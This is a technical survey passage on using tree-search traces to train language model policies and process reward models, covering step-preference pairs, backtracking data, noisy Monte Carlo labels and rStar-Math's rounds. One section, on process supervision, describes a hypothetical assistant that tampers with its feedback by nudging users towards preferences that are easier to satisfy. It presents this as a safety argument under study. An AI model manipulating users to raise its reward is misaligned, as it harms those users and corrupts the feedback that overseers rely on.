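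Xie and colleagues also ran the same training with pairs of whole solutions from plain sampling, using a comparable amount of computation. The whole-solution pairs gave 79.7% on GSM8K and 32.9% on MATH, so step pairs from the tree were a point better on GSM8K and slightly worse on MATH. On ARC-Challenge, step pairs gave 76.4% and whole-solution pairs 75.3%. The largest difference was on CommonsenseQA, where step pairs gave 74.8% and whole-solution pairs 63.1%, but training the model to answer directly without written reasoning scored higher than both, at 79.3%.

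### Using more of the tree

Taking only the best and worst step at each depth still discards most of the comparisons in a tree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to use more of them in AlphaLLM-CPL, a successor to AlphaLLM described in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS*. They first fine-tuned the policy on the best trace for each problem. They then paired any two steps with the same parent if their Q-values differed by more than a fixed margin, and did the same with complete traces. For Mistral 7B, this produced 47,000 step pairs and 59,000 pairs of complete traces.

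A value model sets the Q-values in this search. Wang and colleagues chose not to require that one step in a preference pair lead to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, because that would exclude the many steps in the tree that never reach an answer. The drawback is that a mistake by the value model can directly cause a wrong preference.

The other addition is a curriculum, a planned order for the training examples. Each pair gets a weight that combines the difference between the two texts' total rewards with the difference between their log-probabilities under the current policy. Both differences are rescaled to the same range, and the second counts half as much. Pairs with large differences come first, so the policy begins with clear cases that it already tends to get right. To avoid dwelling on one problem, training takes the top pair from every problem before taking the second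 pair from any. The log-probabilities change as the policy learns, so the order changes after each epoch (a full pass through the data).

The results, in per cent, show what each part contributed:

| Training of the policy | Llama 2 7B on GSM8K | Mistral 7B on GSM8K | Llama 3 8B on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 38.5 | 28.2 |
| Imitation of the best trace | 26.5 | 46.7 | 31.0 |
| Then pairs of complete traces | 29.7 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
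| Then best and worst steps, as in Xie and colleagues | 31.7 | 53.9 | 31.4 |
| Then both kinds of pairs in random order, one epoch | 32.4 | 54.8 | 32.2 |
| Then both kinds of pairs with the curriculum, two epochs | 36.5 | 57.3 | 33.1 |

Preference training improved scores well beyond imitation on GSM8K but only a little on MATH. A second epoch in random order lowered all three scores, while a second epoch with the curriculum raised them. Accuracy swung widely during training when only pairs of complete traces were used, and adding step pairs steadied it. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and reported the best one for each method, so all the preference-training scores are probably somewhat higher than a normal run would give.

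### Why whole-trace pairs lose information

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation for the weakness of whole-trace pairs. The log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If two traces share an opening p and then continue with w and l, their difference is

[log π(p | x) + log π(w | x, p)] − [log π(p | x) + log π(l | x, p)] = log π(w | x, p) − log π(l | x, p)

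The shared opening cancels, so the policy learns nothing about it from this pair. That is reasonable for a single comparison, since both traces made the same choices up to that point. But traces from a tree often share long openings, so the early steps may get little training if the data contain only pairs of complete traces. Step pairs provide that training by comparing steps in the shared opening with their alternatives in the tree.

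Their method takes its pairs from a tree-of-thought search, which is simpler than MCTS and uses no rollouts. The model proposes ten next steps at each point, rates each as likely or impossible to help, and keeps the best five partial solutions. Steps on the finally selected paths are marked as preferred, and all other steps with the same parent are marked as rejected, so a rejected step may still be sound. Rejecting only the lowest-rated steps made almost no difference. The method uses no known answers, so the model learns entirely from its own ratings.

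Zhang, Du and colleagues tested it on seven datasets of questions, fact checks and simple arithmetic. With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 38.3% after imitating the selected paths and 40.9% after training on the step pairs. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 45.8% and 49.1%. Running the search for each question was slightly less accurate than training on the step pairs, at 39.1% and 47.8%, and took more than fifty times as long to answer. Training on pairs of complete paths did worse than imitation on the one dataset where they tried it. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, perhaps because their models had imitated the best traces before preference training.

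### Dead ends and recoveries

A selected trace contains only the steps that led to the answer, even if the search tried five bad openings first. A model trained on such traces learns to continue from good steps but gets no practice at noticing a mistake and abandoning it. Step pairs do include mistakes, but only to train the model to make them less often.

Sometimes the policy switches approaches within a single branch, as in the rStar-Math example where it dropped a poor approach at the fourth step. Selection by average Q-value is less likely to pick these traces, because the abandoned steps have low scores from the branches where the policy continued with them.

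The alternative is to write out the search, errors included, and train on that. Gandhi and colleagues did this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used conventional search programs instead of MCTS and recorded every attempted move and backtrack as text. They trained one model on these records for 500,000 puzzles and another on an optimal solution to each of the same puzzles. Only 285,000 of the searches reached the target, yet the model trained on all the searches solved more puzzles than the other. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports the improvement as 25%.

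In Countdown, a move and its consequences fit on one line, but an exhaustive search can still produce more text than a model can take in at once. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Gandhi and colleagues therefore recorded shorter searches guided by rules of thumb, although these solved fewer puzzles.

Another problem is that MCTS often leaves a branch for reasons unrelated to a mistake. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) wrote out an MCTS run on one mathematics problem in the order in which the search visited the steps. The text was full of repetition and backtracking, even from steps with an estimated value of 1, probably because the search gives a bonus to rarely tried steps. A model trained on this text would learn to abandon sound reasoning. A single tree also used up to 20 million tokens, at a cost of about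 $100.

Most attempts therefore rearrange the tree before training on it:

- For chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) merges sampled lines of play into a tree and writes it out depth first, finishing one branch before starting the next. This removes the jumping back and forth.
- *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) joins a wrong branch from an MCTS tree to a correct one, with a stock phrase between them announcing a fresh attempt.
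- *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains on optimal solutions together with separate examples that teach the model when and where to backtrack.
- *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses a program that checks the task to identify failed branches, and turns these into examples of recovery.

Joining branches can teach the model to write the wrong part, because ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example unless the loss excludes it. The model may also use a stock phrase at the wrong moment. The phrase always follows an error in the training data, but the model has to learn when to produce it without knowing the answer.

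It is also unclear how much backtracking helps once its longer outputs are taken into account. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared models trained to backtrack with models trained to answer directly, giving both the same amount of computation at test time. The direct models used theirs to sample many independent solutions. The backtracking models did worse on Countdown but better on Sudoku. The advantage that Gandhi and colleagues found on Countdown may therefore be partly due to their search-trained model's longer outputs. Models trained on written-out searches also tended to copy the search strategy in their data and to write more than necessary. Reinforcement learning afterwards helped the backtracking models find more efficient strategies of their own.

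Another model can also use the tree to write new training traces. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) has a highly capable model compare good and bad branches from MCTS and write a trace based on the comparison. Fine-tuning on 60,000 of these traces gave results comparable to fine-tuning on 590,000 from rejection sampling. Although this method needs fewer training examples, producing each one requires a search and a strong outside model. Retro-Search, which Wei and colleagues describe in their 2025 survey, instead revises existing traces to find shorter ones, removing detours rather than preserving them.

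### Search and plain sampling at equal cost

It is hard to tell from most of this work whether tree search produces better training data than plain sampling with the same amount of computation, because the search usually gets more. *FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair test. Its search keeps every rollout as part of the tree. On a set of 46,000 problems, it used about 26,200 tokens per problem and found 5.9 correct traces on average, while plain sampling used 27,800 tokens and found 3.5. Part of this gain comes from reuse, because a rollout that starts halfway through a solution only has to generate the second half.

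Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each collection, with at most 16 traces per problem. The model trained on search results scored 74.0% on MATH and averaged 55.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 70.0% and 52.7% for the model trained on plain samples. Adding DPO on pairs from the tree raised the average to 56.6%.

The search collection was larger, with 288,000 traces against 197,000, but size alone does not explain the result. When Li and colleagues allowed only five traces per problem, the search collection shrank to 132,000 and the model still averaged 54.8%, more than any model trained on plain samples. On MATH, however, the lead at that size was only one point, 73.0% to 72.0%. It grew to four points largely because the plain-sampling score fell as traces were added. The averages also depend heavily on a few problems. About three quarters of the gap between 55.6% and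 52.7% comes from AIME and AMC, where the model trained on search results solved three more problems on each test.

The setup limits what it shows about self-improvement in two ways. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote all the traces for a 7-billion-parameter one, so the student learned from a much stronger teacher, and did so only once. The search also placed different worked examples before each new branch. Li and colleagues credit these examples with helping to solve more problems, but plain sampling could use them too.

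Plain sampling can also have an advantage on an equal budget, because it nearly always produces a complete answer. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) found that its tree search produced more accurate solutions within a fixed number of tokens but finished a solution for fewer problems than some of the alternatives. The study did not train a model on the results, so it is unknown whether the extra accuracy would make up for the problems without a finished solution.

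None of these comparisons is conclusive. Li and colleagues found an advantage for search, while Xie and colleagues found almost no difference in mathematics. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting computation so that results can be compared. A decisive test would have the same model write the traces and learn from them, on the same problems and with the same number of training examples. It would also have to count the computation used for every candidate step the search discards and every call to a reward model.

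## Turning the tree into training data for the reward model

Fine-tuning the policy uses only a small part of each tree, mostly steps that led to correct answers. Training the reward model also requires steps that failed, so that it learns to give bad steps low scores. The tree records how the rollouts through each step ended, and researchers convert these records into training labels. No one has to label the steps by hand, but final answers are only indirect evidence of whether a step is good.

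### From rollouts to labels

A Monte Carlo label is a training label for a step, based on how many continuations from that step reach the correct answer. A soft label is the fraction that reach it. A hard label is 1 if at least one reaches it and 0 otherwise. In the earlier worked tree, step A has a soft label of 0.8 and step B has a soft label of 0.33, but both have a hard label of 1.

Training then adjusts the model's score r for a step to reduce one of three losses, where y is the label:

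- Cross-entropy: −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]
- Squared error: (r − y)²
- Pairwise ranking: −log σ(r_A − r_B), where A is the better step and σ is the function from the DPO loss

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft labels. The ranking loss requires only knowing which of two steps ranks higher.

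Suppose the model starts by scoring A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. With hard labels, the cross-entropy is 0.51 for A and 0.69 for B, so training raises both scores and pushes B's score up harder, even though B is the worse step. With soft labels, training on the squared error raises A's score towards 0.8 and lowers B's towards 0.33. The ranking loss depends only on the gap between the scores. It starts at 0.64 and shrinks as A's score rises further above B's.

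It is unclear whether steps after a mistake should count as correct. If a step finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but useless. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, removed every step after the first one labeled 0.

### Why rStar-Math ranks steps

Guan and colleagues argue that Q-values are too imprecise to serve as targets, even after many rollouts. Even an expert would struggle to rank several correct steps, let alone give each a score. Telling good steps from bad ones is much easier, so they use the Q-values only for that.

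At each point in the tree before the final step, they pair each of the two candidate steps with the highest Q-values with each of the two with the lowest, which makes four pairs. The preferred steps must lead to a correct final answer and the rejected ones to a wrong answer. All four steps continue the same partial solution. For the final step, they compare complete traces instead, because the same reasoning rarely ends in two different answers. They pair the two correct traces with the highest average Q-values with the two wrong traces with the lowest. Problems on which every trace succeeded or every trace failed provide no pairs.

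The process preference model (PPM) starts as a copy of the fine-tuned policy. Guan and colleagues replace its output layer with one that produces a single number between −1 and 1, and train it with

L = −¼ Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The sum runs over the four pairs, where y⁺ is the partial solution ending in the preferred step and y⁻ is the one ending in the rejected step. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so σ never exceeds 0.88. The loss constrains only differences between scores, so a PPM score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, although the search adds it to a total of +1 and −1 results.

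To test the ranking loss, Guan and colleagues trained two other reward models on data from the fourth round. One was an outcome reward model. The other was a process reward model fitted to the Q-values with squared error. The outcome model can score only complete solutions, so they used it for best-of-N selection, in which the policy samples N solutions and the reward model picks one. The other two guided MCTS. These were the accuracies, in per cent, at the start of 2025:

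| Reward model and method | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Olympiad Bench | College Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, best-of-N | 82.6 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Q-value model, MCTS | 88.2 | 46.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 | 57.6 | 94.6 |
| PPM, MCTS | 89.4 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 65.3 | 59.0 | 95.0 |

The PPM scored highest on every benchmark, but it beat the Q-value model by only 1.2 points on MATH and one problem on AIME. The outcome model was much further behind. Part of that gap must come from the search, since the outcome model could only be used to choose among finished solutions, while the others could guide the policy during generation.

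Ranking doesn't remove all the noise, because some rejected steps may have had only one rollout, which failed by chance. Ranking also doesn't help when the order is wrong. If the policy usually recovers from a certain mistake but rarely finishes a sound, difficult approach, the mistake has the higher Q-value, and the PPM learns to prefer it.

### The label depends on the policy

That last problem affects every kind of Monte Carlo label, because the label measures whether this policy can still reach the answer from a given point, not whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues therefore see a model trained on such labels as essentially a value model, which predicts the final result, even if its makers call it something else.

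A forecast of whether the policy will succeed may be just what a search needs, because a correct step is of little use to a policy that cannot continue from it. The harm comes when researchers treat the forecast as a judgment of the reasoning, for example when they pick traces for the next policy to imitate.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of error, both from a reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels. One problem asks for the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution reaches 3 × 7 × 481 and then treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. The model gave this step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, it gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23 in decimal.

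More sampling can make hard labels worse. Suppose a step is wrong, but the policy corrects the mistake in one continuation out of ten. The chance that at least one of n continuations reaches the right answer is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With 8 continuations, the wrong step has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1, and with 64 the chance is more than 99%.

More rollouts have the opposite effect on a correct step from which the policy succeeds just as rarely. Eight rollouts may well all fail, the weakness already noted in OmegaPRM, but 64 almost never do. Because the wrong step and the correct step have the same success rate, their soft labels both approach 0.1 as the rollouts accumulate. The two steps therefore can't be distinguished by the final answers of rollouts from this policy, however many are sampled.

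Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried to remedy this by requiring more than one success before calling a step correct. Using 3 million training examples with eight continuations per step, they raised the threshold one success at a time. Results got worse as the threshold rose, and the original rule, under which any success counts, worked best. The stricter rules presumably rejected more sound steps on hard problems than they caught wrong ones. The balance could be different with 64 continuations, which they did not test.

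A stronger policy reduces underestimation, where the first step with no successful rollouts comes before the real mistake, but worsens overestimation, where that step comes too late. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran eight rollouts from every step of 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first mistake, using four models to write the continuations. Underestimation occurred mainly on problems that the model rarely solved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the more capable model, overestimation was concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it is best able to recover from somebody else's error. When this model's rollouts indicated a mistake, they usually placed it slightly too late.

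### What expert readers found

The 3,400 solutions come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well a model finds the first error in a solution or recognises that there is none. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each one, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, so the hardest cases to judge are probably missing.

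The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: a on solutions with an error and b on solutions without one.

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that never reports an error gets 0, however many sound solutions it passes.

In the same annotation, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may produce fewer of these false positives, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model tested. False positives also affect the labels in a second way, since a continuation that counts as a success may itself contain an error.

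Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then compared sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of four datasets. Two had hard Monte Carlo labels: Math-Shepherd, a public dataset, and a larger one of their own. The third used the solutions from their own dataset, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, judged each step. The fourth was PRM800K, which has human labels. The last column shows the average accuracy over seven benchmarks when each reward model picked one of eight sampled solutions.

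| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, own data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human readers, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the fewest examples, and their advantage grew with problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the model trained on the larger set of Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo model scored 19.4 and the human-label model 50.7. The Monte Carlo model scored so low because it found the first error in only 12.7% of the faulty solutions and wrongly reported errors in more than half of the correct ones. The human labels covered only MATH problems, so their advantage carried over to problems harder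 than those in the training data.

Xie, Xu and colleagues labelled steps from PRM800K with rollouts from seven Qwen models, and 61–67% of the hard labels matched the human ones. Neither bigger models nor more rollouts produced better labels. A reward model trained on such labels from 128,000 solutions averaged 30.4 on ProcessBench.

In a best-of-8 test, the reward model also did worse than having no reward model. The policy, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, averaged 72.7% on four benchmarks with greedy decoding, in which it writes a single solution and always takes the most probable next token. When the reward model chose among eight samples, accuracy fell to 71.5%. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, reached 75.8% on the same task. With a weaker 3-billion-parameter policy, however, the same reward model scored slightly higher than greedy decoding, at 60.4% against 59.8%.

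All these Monte Carlo labels come from sampling independent continuations from each step of a finished solution, without tree search. Q-values from a full MCTS also depend on final answers, so they must share the basic flaw, but none of these studies measured how much by comparing them with expert labels. The search could make overestimation worse, because it directs later rollouts towards continuations that have already recovered from a mistake. Pairs like those in rStar-Math may avoid many of the doubtful cases, because they use only the steps with the highest and lowest Q-values.

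### How final answers hid the problem

In the comparison of label sources, the model with the best ProcessBench score ranked only third in best-of-8 selection. Most earlier work had evaluated reward models by best-of-N alone, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues think this hid the weakness of the labels.

Best-of-N counts a choice as right if the final answer is right. A reward model therefore gains a point for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps, and rejecting that solution can only lower its score. On solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

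The position of the low scores also suggests that some of these models score solutions mostly by their final answers, much like an outcome reward model. A solution's overall score is often the product of its step scores or the lowest of them, and both depend heavily on the lowest-scoring step. For four public process reward models, that step was the last one in more than 40% of the solutions, and the last step usually states the final answer.

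Multiplication doesn't suit Monte Carlo scores, because each score already estimates the whole solution's chance of success. If three steps have success rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the product of 0.32 counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on judgments of individual steps.

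### Repairing the labels

The most successful fix checks the labels from rollouts against a language model's judgment. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read every solution and kept only those where it placed the first error at the same point as the rollout labels. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 examples, and the model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on Qwen's labels for all of them.

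Hard labels clearly outperformed soft labels on the filtered data, though the two had performed about equally on the unfiltered data, probably because noise hid any difference. A soft label of 0.6 for a sound step teaches the model to doubt that step, and this became the larger problem once filtering had removed the worst errors.

For their final models, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues started from 3 million examples with hard labels and kept 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and its choices were correct 67.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. It also outscored its judge, which got 61.2 when prompted to find the errors directly. But the judge is ten times the size of the model being trained, so with it in the loop, the model is no longer improving using only its own resources.

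Xie, Xu and colleagues give a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a narrower task. It reads each continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. If it was the only success among eight continuations, the step's hard label changes from 1 to 0. Agreement with human labels rose to 67–69%, which still left about three labels in ten wrong, and the ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3. The method cannot catch silent repairs, in which the policy continues with the right value without mentioning the error.

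The next repair deals with those remaining errors, particularly correct steps with a label of 0. Xie, Xu and colleagues train a reward model, let it rescore its own training data, and replace a label y with the model's score r wherever

|r − y| > δ

They repeat this three times, with δ at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a sound step has a label of 0 and the model scores it at 0.8, the label becomes 0.8. Relabelling works if the model has learned the general pattern from the many good labels and disagrees mainly with the bad ones. If the model has learned a systematic error, relabelling would spread that error to more of the data. In their experiments the score rose again, from 44.3 to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy improved with each repair, to 74.7% and then 75.9%, 0.1 points above majority voting.

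Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, does not use a judge. It first measures how often the model solves a problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence, and runs step-by-step rollouts only on problems where self-confidence is high. It then divides a step's success rate by the self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1. If the model solves a problem half the time from the start and 40% of the time after a certain step, the label for that step is 0.8 instead of 0.4. This keeps a weak model's failures from counting against a sound step. SCAN uses these soft labels only in the last two steps before the apparent error, where the true error is most likely to be. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

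SCAN reached 56.8 on ProcessBench with 101,000 examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 59.1 with 197,000 examples from three models. The same base model scored 56.5 when trained on human labels. Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points, but they measure it from the 19.9 scored by a model they only prompted to find errors, not from the score of a reward model trained on unrepaired Monte Carlo labels.

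The averages also don't show how weak some of these methods are on hard problems. SCAN's lead over human labels comes from GSM8K and MATH. On OlympiadBench it scored 45.9, against 50.7 for the human-labelled model, because it reported errors in more than half of the sound solutions, while the human-labelled model did so in only about 13%. The relabelling method of Xie, Xu and colleagues also rejected about 40% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. A small policy often cannot finish a difficult problem from a correct beginning, and adjusting its labels afterwards doesn't supply the missing evidence that the beginning was correct. The Qwen model with the 72-billion-parameter judge rejected only about 15% of them.

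Discarding data can work as well as correcting it. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models for problems with images. Their dataset had 3.2 million steps with 16 continuations each, and under the any-success rule only 3.6% of the steps counted as wrong. Many steps were labelled correct after only one or two successes, and they argue that these behave like wrong steps with flipped labels. They therefore favoured solutions that contain both correct and wrong steps and whose correct steps have high success rates. Training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, worked as well as training on the full dataset. This is compatible with the finding that stricter thresholds do harm, because a doubtful step that is left out doesn't have to be labelled right or wrong.

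### Process supervision without a judge of the process

Much of the interest in process reward models comes from the distinction between outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, and process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested this distinction in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). To get feedback on the steps of GSM8K solutions, they asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution.

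The two kinds of supervision gave nearly the same number of wrong answers. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of the problems wrong, and one trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% wrong. The gap in reasoning was larger, since 11.4% of the first model's solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's. These last two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

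*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made a stronger case for process supervision, with more data. OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, creating the PRM800K dataset. The reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, more than an outcome reward model or majority voting did, and its lead widened as the number of sampled solutions grew. Because the two reward models had different training data, the paper also reports a smaller comparison that used identical solutions for both methods, labelled by the large process reward model instead of people. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision at every dataset size.

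Both papers also favour process supervision for safety reasons. Lightman and colleagues write that it directly rewards a chain of reasoning that people endorse, and that people can interpret it more easily. Uesato and colleagues add an argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts the source of its own feedback. They imagine an assistant that repeatedly interacts with the same users. If training rewards total user satisfaction, the assistant may learn to nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action by itself, a nudge's effect on later ratings does not increase its reward, so training gives the assistant no incentive to nudge.

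These arguments depend on somebody judging the step itself. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who scores intermediate steps may still be relying on the outcome, and that this counts as outcome supervision. Monte Carlo labels are also outcome supervision, because they score each step by how the rollouts from it end. A reward model trained on them scores individual steps, as a process reward model does, but lacks the property that made process supervision attractive. In the example of the assistant, rollouts that start after a nudge would end in higher satisfaction, so the nudge would receive a high label.

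A mathematics problem with a fixed answer leaves much less room for this. Wrong reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome labels carry some information about the process. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer and check against it. A reward model can also select training solutions better than the labels it learned from. Using this one instead of the answer check alone reduced the share of correct-answer solutions with a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5%.

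Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold elsewhere, in part because incorrect steps rarely lead to the right answer in the problems they studied. The ProcessBench counts support the warning even within mathematics. On GSM8K, the dataset they used, 3.5% of the solutions with right answers had a wrong step. On Omni-MATH, more than half did, and its problems are closer in difficulty to those where people would want help checking a solution. In a training loop, a reward model with these errors also helps select the data for its successor.

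The judge in the Qwen team's filter partly fills this gap because it reads the step, not just the result. But the judge is a language model that makes its own errors, and the filter keeps a solution only when the rollouts agree with the judge. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate process supervision. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels still come mostly from human annotators or sampled continuations. The paper proposes a third source, which is labels based on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It uses these labels to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

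## Whether the gains accumulate from round to round

Running the loop more than once should help because a better policy and a better reward model make the next search stronger, and a stronger search produces better training data. Scores that rise from round to round fit this explanation, but they would also rise if later rounds used more computation or if the first round had been badly set up. rStar-Math provides the most evidence because it reports scores for every round and tests part of the loop separately.

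### Four rounds of rStar-Math

Guan and colleagues ran four rounds on the same 747,000 problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 58.8% on MATH. In the table, a problem counts as solved if the search found at least one correct trace for it. The last two columns give the MATH accuracy, as of the start of 2025, of the policy trained on that round's traces, first when it generates a single solution on its own and then when that round's PPM guides a search.

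| Round | Policy that searched | Reward model that guided it | Rollouts per problem | Problems solved (%) | New policy alone (%) | New policy with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 236B | none | 8 | 60.17 | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 7B policy from round 1 | none | 16 | 66.60 | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 7B policy from round 2 | PPM from round 2 | 16 | 77.86 | 75.8 | 87.0 |
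| 4 | 7B policy from round 3 | PPM from round 3 | 16, then up to 128 on unsolved problems | 90.25 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

Accuracy rose at every step between the first round and the fourth on all seven benchmarks, with and without search, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Individual steps are less certain. The MATH scores come from 500 problems, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. In the third round, the policy gained 2.2 points, or 11 problems, and the system with search gained 0.4 points, or two problems.

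On MATH, most of the improvement came early. The policy gained 10.8 points in the first round and between 2 and 4 in each of the others. With search, the second round added 11.4 points and the last two added 2.8 combined. On AIME, the policy alone went from solving none of the 30 problems to solving one, three, five and finally eight, so its gains did not shrink from round to round. On GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, the base model scored 91.6%. The score fell to 88.4% after the first round and recovered only to 89.7% after three more.

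The results with search also reflect a lot of extra computation at test time. For each MATH problem, Guan and colleagues generated eight traces, using an average of about 5,450 tokens for each, or roughly 44,000 tokens per problem. Without search, the fourth-round policy scored 78.4% on MATH, below the 82.6% scored by Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of the same base model. On AIME, however, it scored 26.7%, while Alibaba's version scored 6.0%.

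In every round, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead of continuing from the previous policy, a choice they made after comparing the two in experiments. The later policies therefore did not improve just by training on top of earlier training, since the old policy and PPM influenced the new policy only through the traces they produced. The amount of training still grew, because the search found correct traces for about 674,000 problems in the fourth round, compared with 449,000 in the first.

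### How much the reward model does by itself

To measure the PPM separately, Guan and colleagues kept the policy from the first round and searched with the PPM from each round in turn. The table compares this with the full system, in which both models changed (accuracy in per cent):

| PPM from round | MATH, first-round policy | MATH, policy from the same round | Olympiad Bench, first-round policy | Olympiad Bench, policy from the same round |
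|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 52.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 61.5 | 65.3 |

Changing only the PPM gave 11.8 of the 14.2 points that the full system gained on MATH, and 25.8 of the 29.6 points on Olympiad Bench. Policies of different quality also scored closer together when they shared a PPM. Guan and colleagues trained four base models on the fourth-round traces, and the resulting policies scored between 68.0% and 78.4% on MATH without search, and between 85.4% and 89.4% when the final PPM guided the search.

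The remaining 2.4 points are the policy's contribution when the PPM is already good. The fourth-round policy might have added much more alongside a weak PPM, because it scored 78.4% without search, more than the first-round policy scored with search. Guan and colleagues do not report that combination. The two models are also not fully separate, because each PPM starts as a copy of a fine-tuned policy and may owe some of its improvement to that policy.

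Three quarters of the PPM's improvement on MATH came between the first and second rounds. Guan and colleagues attribute the first PPM's weakness to the first round's unreliable Q-values, which came from half as many rollouts as the second round's. The first PPM was probably also mismatched to the 7-billion-parameter policy it went on to guide. It learned from the successes and failures of a 236-billion-parameter model, which may be able to reach a correct answer from steps where the smaller policy cannot. The largest gain in the run may therefore have come mostly from fixing a bad first reward model, and a single round with more rollouts and the right policy might have achieved much of it.

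### What else changed between rounds

The first round's gains are hard to count as self-improvement because the policy was imitating traces written by a model more than thirty times its size. That round accounts for 10.8 of the 19.6 points that the policy gained on MATH over four rounds. The remaining 8.8 came from traces that the 7-billion-parameter models generated themselves. On AIME, by contrast, seven of the eight additional problems solved were gained after the first round.

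In the third round, the small policy passed the large model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which scored 75.3% on MATH when it wrote one solution. By the fourth round, the small policy was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks, but still behind by 10 points on AMC and about 5 on GSM8K. The loop is meant to improve the training data, and traces from the small model's own search in the second round did make better training data than the large model's traces had in the first. But the second round also used twice as many rollouts, and eight candidates per step instead of five.

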